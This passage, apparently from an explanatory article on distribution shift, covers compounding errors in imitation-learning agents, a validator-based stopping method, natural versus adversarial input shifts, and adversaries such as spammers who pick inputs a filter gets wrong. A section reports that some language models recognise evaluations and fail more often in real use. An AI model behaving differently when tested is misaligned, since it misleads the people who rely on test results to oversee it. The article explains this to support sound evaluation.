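An agent's actions change what it sees later, which usually isn't true of a program that answers separate questions. An agent that edits a file, for example, may have to work with the edited version. If an agent imitates an expert and errs on 1 percent of steps, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. After the first error, it may face situations that the expert never encountered.

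Goel and colleagues study this problem when the environment also responds differently to actions in training and in use. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's situations in the new environment, as in dashcam footage that shows the road but not the steering. It outputs a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, and a rule for when to stop. It must rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, its expected loss before stopping must be at most slightly higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule.

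The expert's recordings help even though the agent will generate its own inputs. As long as the agent has acted exactly as the expert would have, its situations have the same distribution as the expert's. The agent therefore needs to stop before its first deviation. For policies without randomness, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a base policy that fits all the training demonstrations.
2. Choose a small set of other policies that also fit them, called validators.
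3. Follow the base policy until some validator would act differently, then stop.

To see why a few validators are enough, suppose the expert's policy and K validators are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the expert disagrees before every validator with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, this bound is 5 percent. The expert's policy is actually fixed and unknown, but a minimax argument shows that some way of choosing the validators works against every expert in the class.

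Treating each step as a separate PQ problem would require a much lower error at every step. For runs of 100 steps, the bound on the number of demonstrations would grow by a factor of 10,000. The number of demonstrations the validator method needs doesn't grow with the length of the run, as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded.

The method still needs recordings of a competent expert in the new environment. It also leaves out any harm that occurs after the agent stops. This suits a car that can pull over safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

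### When a model can recognise a test

Researchers have found that some language models can distinguish evaluations from real use better than chance, so test scores may be misleading even if the test questions look realistic to people. For example, suppose a model fails on 10 percent of the inputs it classifies as real use and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 5 percent of test inputs and 90 percent of real inputs as real use, it fails on 0.5 percent of test inputs and 9 percent of real inputs.

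This is a density-ratio problem. Inputs that the model classifies as real use are 18 times as common in deployment as in testing, and they include all the failures, so the failure rate rises 18-fold, from 0.5 percent in testing to 9 percent in deployment. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.5 percent more precisely.

### Natural shifts and chosen inputs

The theoretical bounds assume the worst case, in which a model's mistakes are on the inputs that a shift makes more common. A new hospital doesn't choose its patients based on one model's mistakes, and Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on old and new data was more closely related than existing theory predicts. Accuracy on old data is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between models for a similar natural shift when the new data has no labels yet.

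Standard training on very large datasets does not guarantee accuracy in deployment. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen describes a trend among researchers to assume that it does. The X-ray results show why that assumption is risky for particular groups, and the Banking77 results show how far a small language model's performance can fall when the task changes.

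Good average results protect even less against people who choose the inputs. A spammer who finds messages that a filter gets wrong can send only those, which is the worst case in the theory. Learning from feedback can limit how often such attacks succeed, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. But the program adjusts only after it makes mistakes, which is too late if a single mistake could cause irreversible damage.
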